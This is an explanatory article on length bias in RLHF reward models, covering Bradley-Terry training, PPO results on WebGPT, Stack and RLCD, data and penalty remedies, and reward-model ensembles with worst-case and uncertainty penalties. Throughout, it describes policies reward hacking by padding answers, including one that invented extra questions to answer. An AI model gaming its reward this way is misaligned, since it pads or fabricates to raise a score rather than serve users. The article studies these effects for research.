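# Response length as a test of reward model ensembles, uncertainty penalties and separate reward heads

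## Why a reward model pays for longer answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it when nobody can write down what makes an answer good, but most people can tell which of two answers they prefer. It became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as one part of today's post-training, alongside fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check.

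RLHF tends to make models write longer answers. Some of the extra length is useful, but some is there only because the learned reward is higher for longer answers. That second part is a convenient test case for methods meant to protect training from errors in the reward, because word counts are exact and make it easy to check whether a method has corrected this error.

### From preference pairs to a policy

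RLHF starts from an SFT model, a pretrained language model that has had supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Developers then collect preference pairs, which are two answers to the same prompt with one labelled chosen and the other rejected. The labels may come from paid raters, from upvotes on a forum or from another AI model. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on these pairs to give any answer a single score.

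The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a piece of 1950s statistics for paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a rater prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ for prompt $x$ as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the score. Equal scores mean a coin toss, and a gap of 1 means that the higher-scoring answer wins about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In other words, it minimises the loss

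$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)\Big],$$

with $y^+$ the chosen answer and $y^-$ the rejected one.

This loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that adding any constant $C(x)$ to all the scores for a prompt leaves the loss unchanged. This causes trouble when someone compares scores across prompts.

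The last step trains the policy, which is the language model that is supposed to improve. It begins as a copy of the SFT model, and training raises the objective

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}\big).$$

The second term, the KL penalty, uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from that of the SFT model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained on only a limited range of answers, and its scores become less reliable as the policy leaves that range.

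Most of the experiments that follow train the policy with one of two algorithms. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) samples answers from the current policy, compares each answer's reward with the reward a separate network predicted, and makes the better-than-predicted answers more likely, while limiting how far one update can move the policy. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) samples a group of answers to one prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average, so it doesn't need the separate network.

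Best-of-n is simpler still and doesn't train the policy further. It samples $n$ answers from the SFT model, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. This can't move the output very far, because the KL divergence from the SFT model is at most $\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$, or about 1.8 for $n = 16$. Eisenstein and colleagues got much larger values from reinforcement learning. Best-of-n also can't return an answer longer than the longest one in the sample, whereas PPO can keep making answers longer.

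All of these methods favour answers that the reward model scores highly, even when the high score is a mistake. The result is reward hacking, where the score rises without any improvement in the quality it is meant to measure.

### How length gets into the reward

A reward model's bias towards longer answers starts in the preference data, where the longer answer is chosen somewhat more often. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, gives the usual explanation, that people find complex answers hard to judge and take length as a sign of thoroughness. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how often the longer answer was chosen in three datasets. The figure was 55.7% in WebGPT, where people labelled answers to open-ended questions, 59.6% for technical questions labelled by upvotes on Stack Exchange, and 63.1% in RLCD, a set of dialogues with synthetic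 labels.

Singhal and colleagues found signs that reward models exaggerate the raters' small lean toward longer answers. Over several passes through the training data, they recorded the margin by which the reward model scored each pair's chosen answer above the rejected one. Most margins stayed close to zero, so the model was learning little from most pairs. In most of the pairs with large positive margins, the raters had chosen the longer answer. When the model confidently preferred the rejected answer, that answer was usually the longer one. Length is an easy cue to learn because it is available in every pair, it is right more often than not, and using it takes no understanding of the question. On WebGPT, the finished reward model predicted 61.5% of the raters' choices correctly, about six points better than a rule that always picks the longer answer.

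Policy training then amplifies the cue. The objective with the KL penalty has a known optimum,

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

and a little arithmetic with it shows how a slight lean can become a large shift. Suppose raters pick the longer of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time. Bradley-Terry translates that into a score gap of $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, about 0.2. Take $\beta = 0.05$, the value that Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, used. The optimal policy then multiplies the odds of the longer answer by $e^{0.2/0.05} = e^4$, or roughly 55. If the reward model goes on paying at the same rate, an answer longer again by the same amount gets the same factor a second time. Real training runs need not reach the optimum and real scores are not this well calibrated, so the number is only an illustration.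 But the direction is right, and the next section gives measured gains.

So the policy ends up writing responses of a kind that was rare in the reward model's training data. In a summarisation dataset that Eisenstein and colleagues used, the chosen summaries were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, and both were much shorter than what the policy wrote after RLHF. The preference pairs provide almost no evidence about whether a summary of that length is any good, so the reward model scores it by extending a trend from shorter texts.

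### Length that people want and length that they don't

A fuller explanation usually takes more words, and a rater may be right to prefer it, so not every long answer is a case of reward hacking. Length bias here means only the part of a reward model's preference for longer answers that better content does not justify. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) defines it in much the same way, as high scores for long responses regardless of how helpful they are.

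The two kinds of payment tend to arrive together. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers a newer sort of training, in which a grader checks each answer against a list of criteria. Over one run the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Longer answers satisfied more of the criteria that ask for something to be present, which is what one would hope for from a more complete answer. They also made more claims, and each extra claim is one more chance to be wrong. (The paper reports these as correlations and doesn't claim that the criteria caused the growth.)

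Preference data alone can't show whether raters prefer length itself or the content that comes with it. If the longer answer in every pair contains a worked example that the shorter one lacks, and raters choose it 60% of the time, a reward for worked examples and a reward for length fit the choices equally well. Collecting more pairs of the same kind doesn't help, because both rewards predict the same probability for every pair. The two rewards disagree on a long answer with no worked example, which a policy may start to produce. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) states the general result that many reward functions explain the same preference data, so a spurious feature can be indistinguishable from a relevant one. Shen and colleagues describe length as a confounder, entangled with both the content and the raters' habits.

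Separating the effect of length from the effect of quality requires information from outside the preference pairs. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used school maths problems, whose answers can be checked. For each problem they produced a correct solution (171 words on average), a padded version of it (477 words) and an incorrect solution (184 words). An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often, padded or not. The padded and unpadded solutions are both correct, so any gap comes from the padding. The limitation is that most of what people ask a chatbot has no answer key.

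Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, measured the effect of length without an answer key. They asked a language model to make answers longer or shorter without changing anything else, and compared the scores. Because rewriting also fixes typos and tidies the formatting, they had each rewrite rewritten back to its original length and compared the two rewritten versions, so that these changes cancelled out. The measured effect of length was much smaller than in a plain comparison of long and short answers, and they suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of the evaluation data. This is a reason to doubt raw correlations between length and reward. However, no rewriter can add a hundred words and leave the content exactly as it was. The study also didn't train a policy on the reward models, and a policy could still learn to write much longer answers even if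 the effect per word is small.

The ambiguity also limits what any correction can achieve. A method that removes all dependence on length will give too low a reward to good answers on prompts where people did want the detail.

### Why length makes a good test

Despite these complications, length is about the easiest reward error to study. One line of code can count characters or tokens, so measuring length doesn't require a judge whose own biases might distort the result. With flattery or false confidence, someone first has to decide what counts.

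One also usually knows whether a reward model wrongly favours longer or shorter answers. The models of 2023 favoured longer ones. Current models need checking, since Fein and colleagues found that an older reward model favoured padded solutions while several newer ones scored them lower, apparently because their developers had curated the training data against verbosity. Some of those newer models would score a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

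The error appears in separately trained reward models, which matters most for the defences below. Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models from different random seeds, and all of them pushed summaries in the same direction. A shared error like this is hard to handle with any method that relies on reward models disagreeing.

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and combines the scores, for instance by averaging them. The hope is that the models make different mistakes, so that when one overrates an answer, the others lower the combined score.

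An uncertainty penalty lowers an answer's reward by an amount that grows with the estimated uncertainty of its score, which is often measured by how much the members of an ensemble disagree. This reduces the policy's incentive to produce answers with uncertain scores.

A reward model with separate heads has two outputs. The length head is trained to track response length, and the quality head is trained not to. Policy training uses only the quality head.

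### Two ways to correlate length with reward

Most of the experiments report how strongly reward goes with length as a single number between −1 and 1. The Pearson correlation measures how close the points come to a straight line. For lengths $\ell_i$ and scores $r_i$ with means $\bar\ell$ and $\bar r$ it is

$$\frac{\sum_i (\ell_i - \bar\ell)(r_i - \bar r)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\ell_i - \bar\ell)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2}}.$$

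The rank correlation, or Spearman correlation, applies the same formula to the ranks, so the shortest answer counts as 1, the next as 2, and so on. It detects any steady rise, straight or curved, and one unusually long answer can't dominate it.

The choice between those two matters less than which answers go into the calculation. A pooled correlation is calculated over all the answers to all the prompts. A within-prompt correlation is calculated separately for each prompt and then averaged over prompts. Here is an invented example with three answers to each of two prompts.

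| Prompt | Length in words | Score | Score after a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did the Suez Canal open? | 20 | 3 | 3 |
| | 40 | 2 | 2 |
| | 60 | 1 | 1 |
| How does a bill become law? | 200 | 8 | 3 |
| | 220 | 7 | 2 |
| | 240 | 6 | 1 |

Within each prompt, shorter answers score higher, and the correlation between length and score is −1. Across all six answers, the Pearson correlation between length and the original scores is 0.88 (the rank correlation is 0.54). These pooled correlations are positive only because the second prompt has longer answers and higher scores. The last column subtracts 5 points from every score for the second prompt, which lowers the pooled Pearson correlation to −0.18 without changing how the reward model ranks answers to the same prompt.

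This is the free constant $C(x)$ from the Bradley-Terry loss. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) explain in *Poolwise* that a shift depending only on the prompt leaves every best-of-n choice unchanged but can alter any decision that compares scores across prompts. The shift also cancels in GRPO, which compares answers within a group, and in the formula for the optimal policy. The within-prompt figure is therefore the one to use for predicting how a reward model will affect the length of a policy's answers.

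Real reward models show the same split. One of the newer models that Fein and colleagues tested, built on Llama 3.1, gave padded solutions lower scores, but its pooled rank correlation with length on a general benchmark was still 0.27. In *PIKA* (2025), a study of synthetic training data with five candidate answers to each of 5,000 prompts, the pooled correlation was 0.31. The longest answer scored highest for 30.8% of the prompts, compared with 20% expected by chance. Singhal and colleagues measured the correlation within prompts. They sampled eight answers to each prompt, calculated the Pearson correlation across the eight, and averaged the results over prompts.

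## PPO on three preference datasets and how much of its gain was length

Researchers had noticed before 2023 that answers grow longer during RLHF, but most dismissed this as an artefact of PPO. Singhal and colleagues (October 2023, revised July 2024) measured how much of PPO's improvement came from length, then tried to find which part of the training caused the increase in length.

Singhal and colleagues used the three preference datasets described above: WebGPT (19,600 pairs), Stack Exchange, or Stack (100,000), and RLCD (40,000). A language model wrote both answers in each RLCD pair, and the rejected answer came from a prompt that asked, for example, for an unhelpful response. The team started every reward model and policy in the main experiments from Llama-7B, an open model from early 2023 that is small by today's standards. For each dataset, they trained a reward model, ran PPO against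 it for 150 to 200 steps with a KL coefficient of 0.04, and compared the policy with the SFT model on 500 held-out prompts.

Mean answer length rose on all three datasets, from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. (A token is a word or part of a word.) The Stack figure understates the growth, because generation stopped at 256 tokens and nearly every answer must have reached that limit. Some of the Stack answers printed in the paper break off in mid-sentence. On WebGPT, the policy could write at most 156 tokens during training but averaged 230 under the higher limit at test time, well past any length that PPO had rewarded.

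### Comparing answers of similar length

If a policy earns more reward only because it writes more, its advantage should disappear when its answers are compared with SFT answers of the same length. Singhal and colleagues sorted all the answers into buckets 20 tokens wide. In each bucket $b$ they took the mean reward of the PPO answers, subtracted the mean reward of the SFT answers, and then averaged these differences over the buckets, weighting each by the number of answers $n_b$ it held. They called the result the non-length reward gain:

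$$\mathrm{NRG} = \frac{\sum_b n_b\,\big(\bar r_b^{\,\mathrm{PPO}} - \bar r_b^{\,\mathrm{SFT}}\big)}{\sum_b n_b}.$$

In an invented example with two length buckets, short answers have a mean reward of 1.0 before training and 1.1 after, and long answers have 2.0 before and 2.1 after. The SFT model writes short answers 80% of the time, so its mean reward is 1.2. The trained policy writes long answers 80% of the time, so its mean is 1.9. The total gain is 0.7, but the gain within each bucket is only 0.1. About 14% of the improvement therefore came from something other than length, and the rest came from writing long answers more often.

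On WebGPT, the mean reward rose by 0.82, of which 0.02 (2.0%) was non-length gain. The non-length gain was 0.25 out of 0.94 (27.2%) on RLCD and 0.48 out of 0.89 (53.4%) on Stack. The three reward models have different scales, so only the percentages are comparable across datasets.

The WebGPT figure is imprecise because SFT answers averaged 100 tokens and PPO answers 230, so few buckets contained enough of both to compare. Singhal and colleagues repeated the analysis on policies trained with a KL coefficient of 0.12, which kept the WebGPT answers to about 120 tokens. The share of the gain not due to length was then 15.1% on WebGPT, 56.5% on Stack and 19.1% on RLCD. It's safest to conclude that length accounted for most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD and a bit under half on Stack.

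The SFT answers on Stack were already close to the length limit, so PPO had little room to earn reward by writing more, and the 53.4% might have been lower with a limit of 1,000 tokens. Singhal and colleagues point this out, and also suggest that technical questions may give a reward model more to learn besides length.

These percentages also don't measure reward hacking, because comparing answers of equal length removes the reward for useful content that took extra words as well as the reward for padding. Two WebGPT examples in the paper show the difference. Asked which of four mixtures a strong magnet would separate, the SFT model answered "paper cups and plastic cups", while the PPO policy correctly chose the iron and aluminium nails and then discussed all the other options. Asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the SFT model gave one sensible sentence about muscle memory, while the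 policy gave a paragraph that rambled about safety concerns, personal choice and medical conditions. Only the policy's answer about the bed is plainly padded, but the bucket analysis would attribute most of the extra reward for both of its answers to length.

### Rewarding length and nothing else

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores the content of the answer:

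$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|.$$

The reward peaks at 1 when an answer has exactly $L$ tokens and falls linearly on either side. They set $L$ to 156 for WebGPT, where an answer of 78 tokens would earn 0.5, to 250 for Stack and to 120 for RLCD. They kept the KL penalty but also tried a version without it. As a simpler comparison, they sampled eight answers from the SFT model and kept the longest.

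Simulated annotators from *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a set of OpenAI models and prompts that stand in for human raters, picked the better of two answers. The table gives each method's win rate against the SFT model, with the mean length in tokens in brackets. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
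| PPO with the length formula | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length formula, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

So the length formula did about as well as reward models trained on tens of thousands of comparisons. This is only weak evidence that the reward models learned nothing else useful, because the judge tends to prefer longer answers. In *AlpacaFarm*, the simulated annotators preferred the longer answer 64% of the time. A policy can win on that preference just by making its answers longer, and two policies with the same win rate may have reached it in different ways.

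People in the same study preferred the longer answer 62% of the time, so using human judges wouldn't have removed the problem. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) reports that human judges preferred GPT-4's concise answers to a benchmark's standard reference answers only 10.8% of the time, compared with 29.6% when the reference answers were of similar length.

The judge's preference for length can't explain all the results in the table, though. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers produced longer text than the length formula (141 tokens against 118) but still lost slightly to ordinary SFT answers. On RLCD, removing the KL penalty raised the mean length from 98 to 163 tokens and lowered the win rate from 64% to 51%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty steered the policy away from repetitive filler, which the SFT model would rarely write.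 The policy then had to reach the target length by adding description, some of which may have been useful.

They also compared the two kinds of PPO directly. The length-only policy won 48% of the time against ordinary PPO on WebGPT and RLCD, which is close to even. On Stack it won only 43%, a statistically significant loss. Ordinary PPO had therefore learned something besides length from the Stack reward model, even though the two policies' separate win rates against the SFT model were nearly equal, at 59% and 58%.

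Later accounts tend to leave Stack out. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites the study under a heading that states that length explains most of the apparent gain in chat RLHF. That is fair for WebGPT and RLCD but too strong for Stack. The same paper cites better evidence on judges from AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark with a language model as judge. Its correlation with rankings based on human votes rose from 0.94 to 0.98 once its designers controlled for length. Singhal and colleagues had no such correction for their win rates.

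### Changes to PPO

They next tried to stop the growth by changing the PPO stage, in four ways.

They tripled the KL coefficient, from 0.04 to 0.12, to hold the policy closer to the SFT model and so, they hoped, to its length. They tried reward scaling, which subtracts a running mean from each reward and divides the result by a running standard deviation. They added a length penalty,

$$R' = R + \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{N}\right)\sigma,$$

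where $N$ is about the mean length of the SFT answers and $\sigma$ is the running standard deviation of the reward, so that every extra $N$ tokens cost one standard deviation. Finally, they omitted long outputs. Whenever an answer ran more than 24 tokens past the SFT mean, they replaced it with another answer drawn at random from the batch, so that PPO never reinforced it.

The table shows the mean answer length and the win rate against ordinary PPO. "Failed" means the reward did not rise during training.

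| Change | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary PPO) | 230 tokens | 257 tokens | 94 tokens |
| Stronger KL penalty | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Reward scaling | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
| Length penalty | failed | failed | 72, 44% |
| Omitting long outputs | 127, 48% | failed | failed |
| SFT model, no PPO | 100, 42% | 203, 42% | 59, 37% |

On WebGPT, reward scaling and omitting long outputs cut the length by almost half and lowered the win rate by too little to be statistically significant. Every other run that worked lost significantly to ordinary PPO. No method brought the length back to its starting level, and the stronger KL penalty gave slightly longer answers than ordinary PPO on RLCD. All the methods also ended with a lower reward. The losses may be smaller than they appear, since the judge tends to prefer longer answers and most of these policies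 wrote shorter ones.

Reward scaling and the stronger KL penalty gave similar results on WebGPT, probably because the reward appears in the formula for the optimal policy only as $r/\beta$. Dividing the reward by $\sigma$ therefore has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by $\sigma$. Lamparth and colleagues note more generally that two reward models can rank every answer identically and still produce different policies, because the KL penalty interacts with the scale of the scores. Scaling by a $\sigma$ above 1 weakens the reward's influence on the policy without changing which answers score higher.

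Singhal and colleagues took the failed runs as further evidence that PPO relied heavily on length. When they made it hard to earn reward through length, PPO often failed to improve anything else. But the failures may be partly due to adding the penalty to the reward. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* that a policy can earn an added length term just by writing short answers, however bad they are. In their experiments with newer models, this kind of penalty lowered the task reward at every strength they tried. They got better results by multiplying the reward by a factor that shrinks as the answer gets longer, so a worthless answer gains nothing from being short.

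With only one run per setting, it is also hard to tell whether a method gives better answers at a given length or just a different point on the same trade-off between judged quality and length. *ODIN* (2024) later dealt with this by varying the training settings and comparing the whole trade-off. For the methods in the table, the bucket analysis suggests that the trade-off stayed the same. Length accounted for about the same share of the reward gain whichever change Singhal and colleagues made, so the policies had changed less but in much the same way.

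### Changes to the preference data

That left the reward model, which Singhal and colleagues retrained on altered versions of the preference data. Each time, they measured its accuracy, which is the share of unseen pairs where it scores the chosen answer higher, and the within-prompt correlation between reward and length.

| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
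| Balanced by length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Random pairs added | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |
| Middle half by confidence | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |

Balancing the data by length is the most direct remedy. If there are more pairs in which the chosen answer is 20 tokens longer than pairs in which it is 20 tokens shorter, balancing removes the surplus. It does the same for every other length difference, so a rule based on length alone can do no better than chance on the training pairs.

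On WebGPT, balancing the data by length removed the reward model's correlation with length but left its accuracy at 52.6%, so close to chance that Singhal and colleagues didn't run PPO with it. The loss of training data probably doesn't explain the low accuracy. The longer answer won 55.7% of the pairs and the shorter one 44.3%, so balancing had to discard only about a ninth of them, unless longer answers won more often at some length differences and shorter answers at others. Most of what the original reward model learned from WebGPT was apparently length, or something it could not separate from length.

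On RLCD the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, although accuracy fell by seven points. The paper doesn't explain why. The reward model may have switched to another feature that correlates with length, such as the number of suggestions in an answer. Balancing makes length useless as a predictor in the training pairs, but another feature can still rise with length in the answers a policy samples. PPO against this reward model produced answers of 82 tokens, compared with 94 for ordinary PPO, and won only 44% of comparisons between the two.

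Stack is the dataset where balancing worked. The correlation fell from 0.55 to −0.09, and accuracy dropped but stayed well above chance. The policy trained on this reward model wrote shorter answers than the SFT model and still beat ordinary PPO 57% of the time. This is the most convincing win rate in the study, because the judge's preference for longer answers worked against it. It also supports the idea that a reward model can learn more than length from the Stack data, which makes it less likely that the 53.4% was just a product of the token limit.

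Random-pair augmentation keeps all the original data and adds 25% more. Each new pair labels the rejected answer to one question as better than a chosen answer to a different question. The reward model has to learn to prefer even a poor answer to the question over a good answer to something else. Favoring longer answers would, if anything, hurt its accuracy on these pairs, since chosen answers are slightly longer on average and are labeled as worse here. *RRM* (2024) developed this into a full method that also pairs two off-topic answers and labels them as a tie, so that neither is preferred for being longer.

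In the tests on preference pairs, augmentation was the best of the remedies. It lowered the correlation between reward and length on every dataset without reducing accuracy. The policies trained with it were less consistent. On Stack, augmentation beat ordinary PPO 58% of the time with answers of practically the same length (256 tokens), so extra length can't explain the result. On WebGPT it came out about even, at 49%. On RLCD the policy wrote longer answers than ordinary PPO did, 112 tokens against 94, and won only 44% of the comparisons, even though the correlation had dropped from 0.67 to 0.43. A lower correlation in a fixed set of samples doesn't guarantee shorter answers after training, because the reward model may still reward length to some extent and the policy can still gain from writing more.

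### How a small lean becomes a strong correlation

Always choosing the longer answer is right for only 55.7% of the WebGPT pairs, yet the scores of the reward model trained on those pairs have a correlation of 0.72 with length. A correlation measures how consistently the score rises with length, not how steeply, so a reward model that added a thousandth of a point per word and ignored everything else would have a correlation of exactly 1. Squaring 0.72 gives about 0.52, so length accounts for roughly half of the variation in score among answers to the same prompt. The score can depend that heavily on such a weak cue only if the reward model has learned little else from the pairs.

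The way the reward models learned fits this. Their margins stayed near zero for most pairs, and their confident predictions tended to follow length whether they were right or wrong. Singhal and colleagues also plotted how much each pair's margin varied over five passes through the data. WebGPT had the strongest length bias, and its pairs clustered most tightly around zero and hardly moved. On Stack and RLCD, more of the pairs drifted towards confident and correct predictions, which suggests that those datasets contained features other than length that a reward model could learn.

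The last row of the table above is a test of whether a small group of easy pairs was teaching the reward models to rely on length. It uses only the middle half of the pairs, ranked by confidence. This didn't help much. The correlation on WebGPT fell from 0.72 to 0.67, and accuracy fell on all three datasets. The reverse test on RLCD, which cut the middle pairs and trained on the rest, showed the same pattern in the remaining pairs. Removing the easiest RLCD pairs made the dataset behave more like WebGPT, with margins bunched around zero. The reliance on length seems to come from the data as a whole, and filtering out a few bad pairs won't remove it.

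PPO doesn't lengthen answers by itself. Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on judgements of harmlessness, where a short refusal is often the safest answer. Its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, and PPO against it did not make answers longer. So the growth in the main experiments came from what the reward models had learned from the preference data.

They also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. Answers still grew, from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD. The preference data could have caused this growth, but DPO itself may also have contributed, because Lamparth and colleagues describe length bias as a structural weakness of DPO-like methods on unfamiliar inputs. Larger reward models didn't help much either, since moving from 7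 to 13 billion parameters improved accuracy only slightly.

These results come from small models and open datasets of 2023, and Singhal and colleagues warn that they may not carry over to larger commercial systems. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) found similar exaggeration in newer reward models. It tested four of them, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, on pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. On average across the five features, people slightly disliked the feature (a correlation of −0.12 with their choices), while the reward models favoured it (+0.36). These averages don't isolate length, and the human figure is based on only 100 pairs per feature.

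Policies still exploit the length bias. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes training a company's in-house model with GRPO, a process tested first on Qwen3-8B. When the reward model's score was the only signal, the policy learned to lengthen its answers by inventing extra questions and answering them. It drifted so far from the original model that the training was useless, and the developers had to add a length penalty and a KL penalty.

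## Worst-case scoring and uncertainty penalties

A length penalty only helps against an error that somebody has already noticed. An ensemble might also catch unnoticed errors, provided its reward models disagree about the answer. The developer has to choose how cautiously to combine their scores.

### Three ways to combine the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for combining the scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$ that $k$ reward models give an answer:

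$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{WCO}} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{UWO}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \big(R_i - R_{\text{mean}}\big)^2.$$

Averaging the scores lets one model that greatly overrates an answer pull up its reward. Worst-case optimisation (WCO) uses the lowest score instead, so a bad answer gets a low reward as long as one model scores it low. Uncertainty-weighted optimisation (UWO) takes the mean and subtracts $\lambda$ times the variance, which measures how far apart the scores are. The developer chooses $\lambda$.

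Here are invented scores from five reward models, with $\lambda = 0.5$.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | WCO | UWO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2.0, 2.2, 1.9, 2.1, 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| Padded | 4, 3, 3, 3, 0 | 2.6 | 0 | 1.68 |
| Padded, if the fifth model overrates it too | 4, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.2 | 3 | 3.12 |

With the scores in the second row, the mean favours the padded answer and the two cautious rules favour the short one. UWO's result depends on $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the padded answer would win by 2.42 to 2.00, and at $\lambda$ of about 0.33 the two answers would tie. With the scores in the third row, all three rules favour the padded answer because no member gives it a low score.

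The cautious rules also need the members' scores to be on a common scale, but the free constant in the Bradley-Terry loss can shift one model's scores relative to the others'. Suppose the first model's scores for this prompt were all 5 points lower. It would still rank the two answers in the same order, but its scores of −3 and −1 would now be the lowest in each row, so WCO would use only that model's scores and switch to the padded answer. A stray constant also inflates the variance, which makes the members seem to disagree more than they do. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty estimates for reward models, calls this problem often overlooked in practice. It adds a term to the training loss, taken from Eisenstein and colleagues, that keeps each model's scores centred on zero.

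### Tests against a gold reward model

Coste and colleagues tested whether the three rules prevent overoptimisation, where the reward model's score keeps rising during training while the true quality of the answers starts to fall. Detecting this requires a true score for every answer, and collecting that many human ratings would have cost too much. They therefore replaced the human raters with a larger reward model, called the gold reward model, following a 2023 paper by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton. The gold model labels the preference pairs, smaller reward models learn from those labels, and the gold model then scores the policy's answers.

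The gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model from *AlpacaFarm*, trained on human preferences. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the smaller reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. Each ensemble had five members trained on the same preference data, which covered 46,000 prompts. The members differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning, which set the starting values of the output layer and the order of the training data. In one version of the data, Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement among human raters.

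The best-of-n experiments went up to $n = 12{,}500$, a KL divergence of about 8.4. With the 44-million-parameter reward models, the ensembles' final gold score was about 30% higher than that of the average single reward model when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when they were noisy. Worst-case optimisation (WCO) and uncertainty-weighted optimisation (UWO) never overoptimised, while using the ensemble's mean reward led to overoptimisation only when the labels were noisy.

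Bradley-Terry scores have an arbitrary zero, so win rates are easier to interpret than percentage gains in score. With noisy labels, answers selected by the ensemble mean beat those selected by a single reward model 57.8% of the time, according to the gold model's scores, compared with 58.3% for WCO and 58.2% for UWO. By this measure, nearly all the benefit in best-of-n came from having five reward models rather than from worst-case scoring or the uncertainty penalty.

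Conservative scoring helped more in PPO, which can move much further from the SFT model. With the 1.3-billion-parameter reward models and noisy labels, the policy trained on the mean beat the single-model policies 56.2% of the time, and the UWO policy beat them 63.1% of the time. With the smallest reward models, the figures were 50.8% and 59.0%. WCO and UWO reduced overoptimisation in PPO, and Coste and colleagues eliminated it by adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01. With noisy labels, a single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which also limited the gold score.

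With noisy labels, the variance among the five scores grew during PPO to about 2.5 times its starting value when the policy was trained on the mean score, but only to about 1.2 times under UWO with $\lambda = 0.1$. The policy trained on the mean had been moving towards answers on which the reward models disagreed, and the penalty largely stopped this. So uncertainty penalties can work as intended when the reward models disagree.

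### If the gold model also favours length

Coste and colleagues don't report the length of the answers, which they capped at 256 tokens. They discuss length only in an appendix, when describing a few sample answers. The answers from the policy trained with PPO on a single reward model were "very long and highly repetitive", and the gold model scored them poorly. They take this as a clear case of overoptimisation, in which long answers earned a high reward regardless of their content.

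In one sample prompt, the user asks for the closest airport to Seattle. The single-model policy replied with about 220 words, most of them variations on the statement that the airport is a major hub. The WCO and UWO policies each wrote a little over 100 words about car rental desks, terminals and airlines, though the airport's name would have been enough. Asked for an analogy for cloud computing, the UWO policy used the phrase "access the data quickly and easily" four times in one paragraph. Coste and colleagues describe the WCO and UWO answers as strong. They are better than the single-model answers but still contain plenty of padding, and two prompts are too few to show how much the penalty removed.

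The gold scores don't settle the matter either, because the gold model may also reward length too much. Suppose that 100 words of padding make an answer worse by 0.3 points, but the gold model adds 0.5 points for every 100 words. The padded answer's gold score rises by 0.2, which counts as an improvement. The gold score would start to fall only when the padding did more damage than the length bonus offset, which may be what happened with the endless sentences about the airport. A policy that pads its answers moderately could therefore go undetected as overoptimised.

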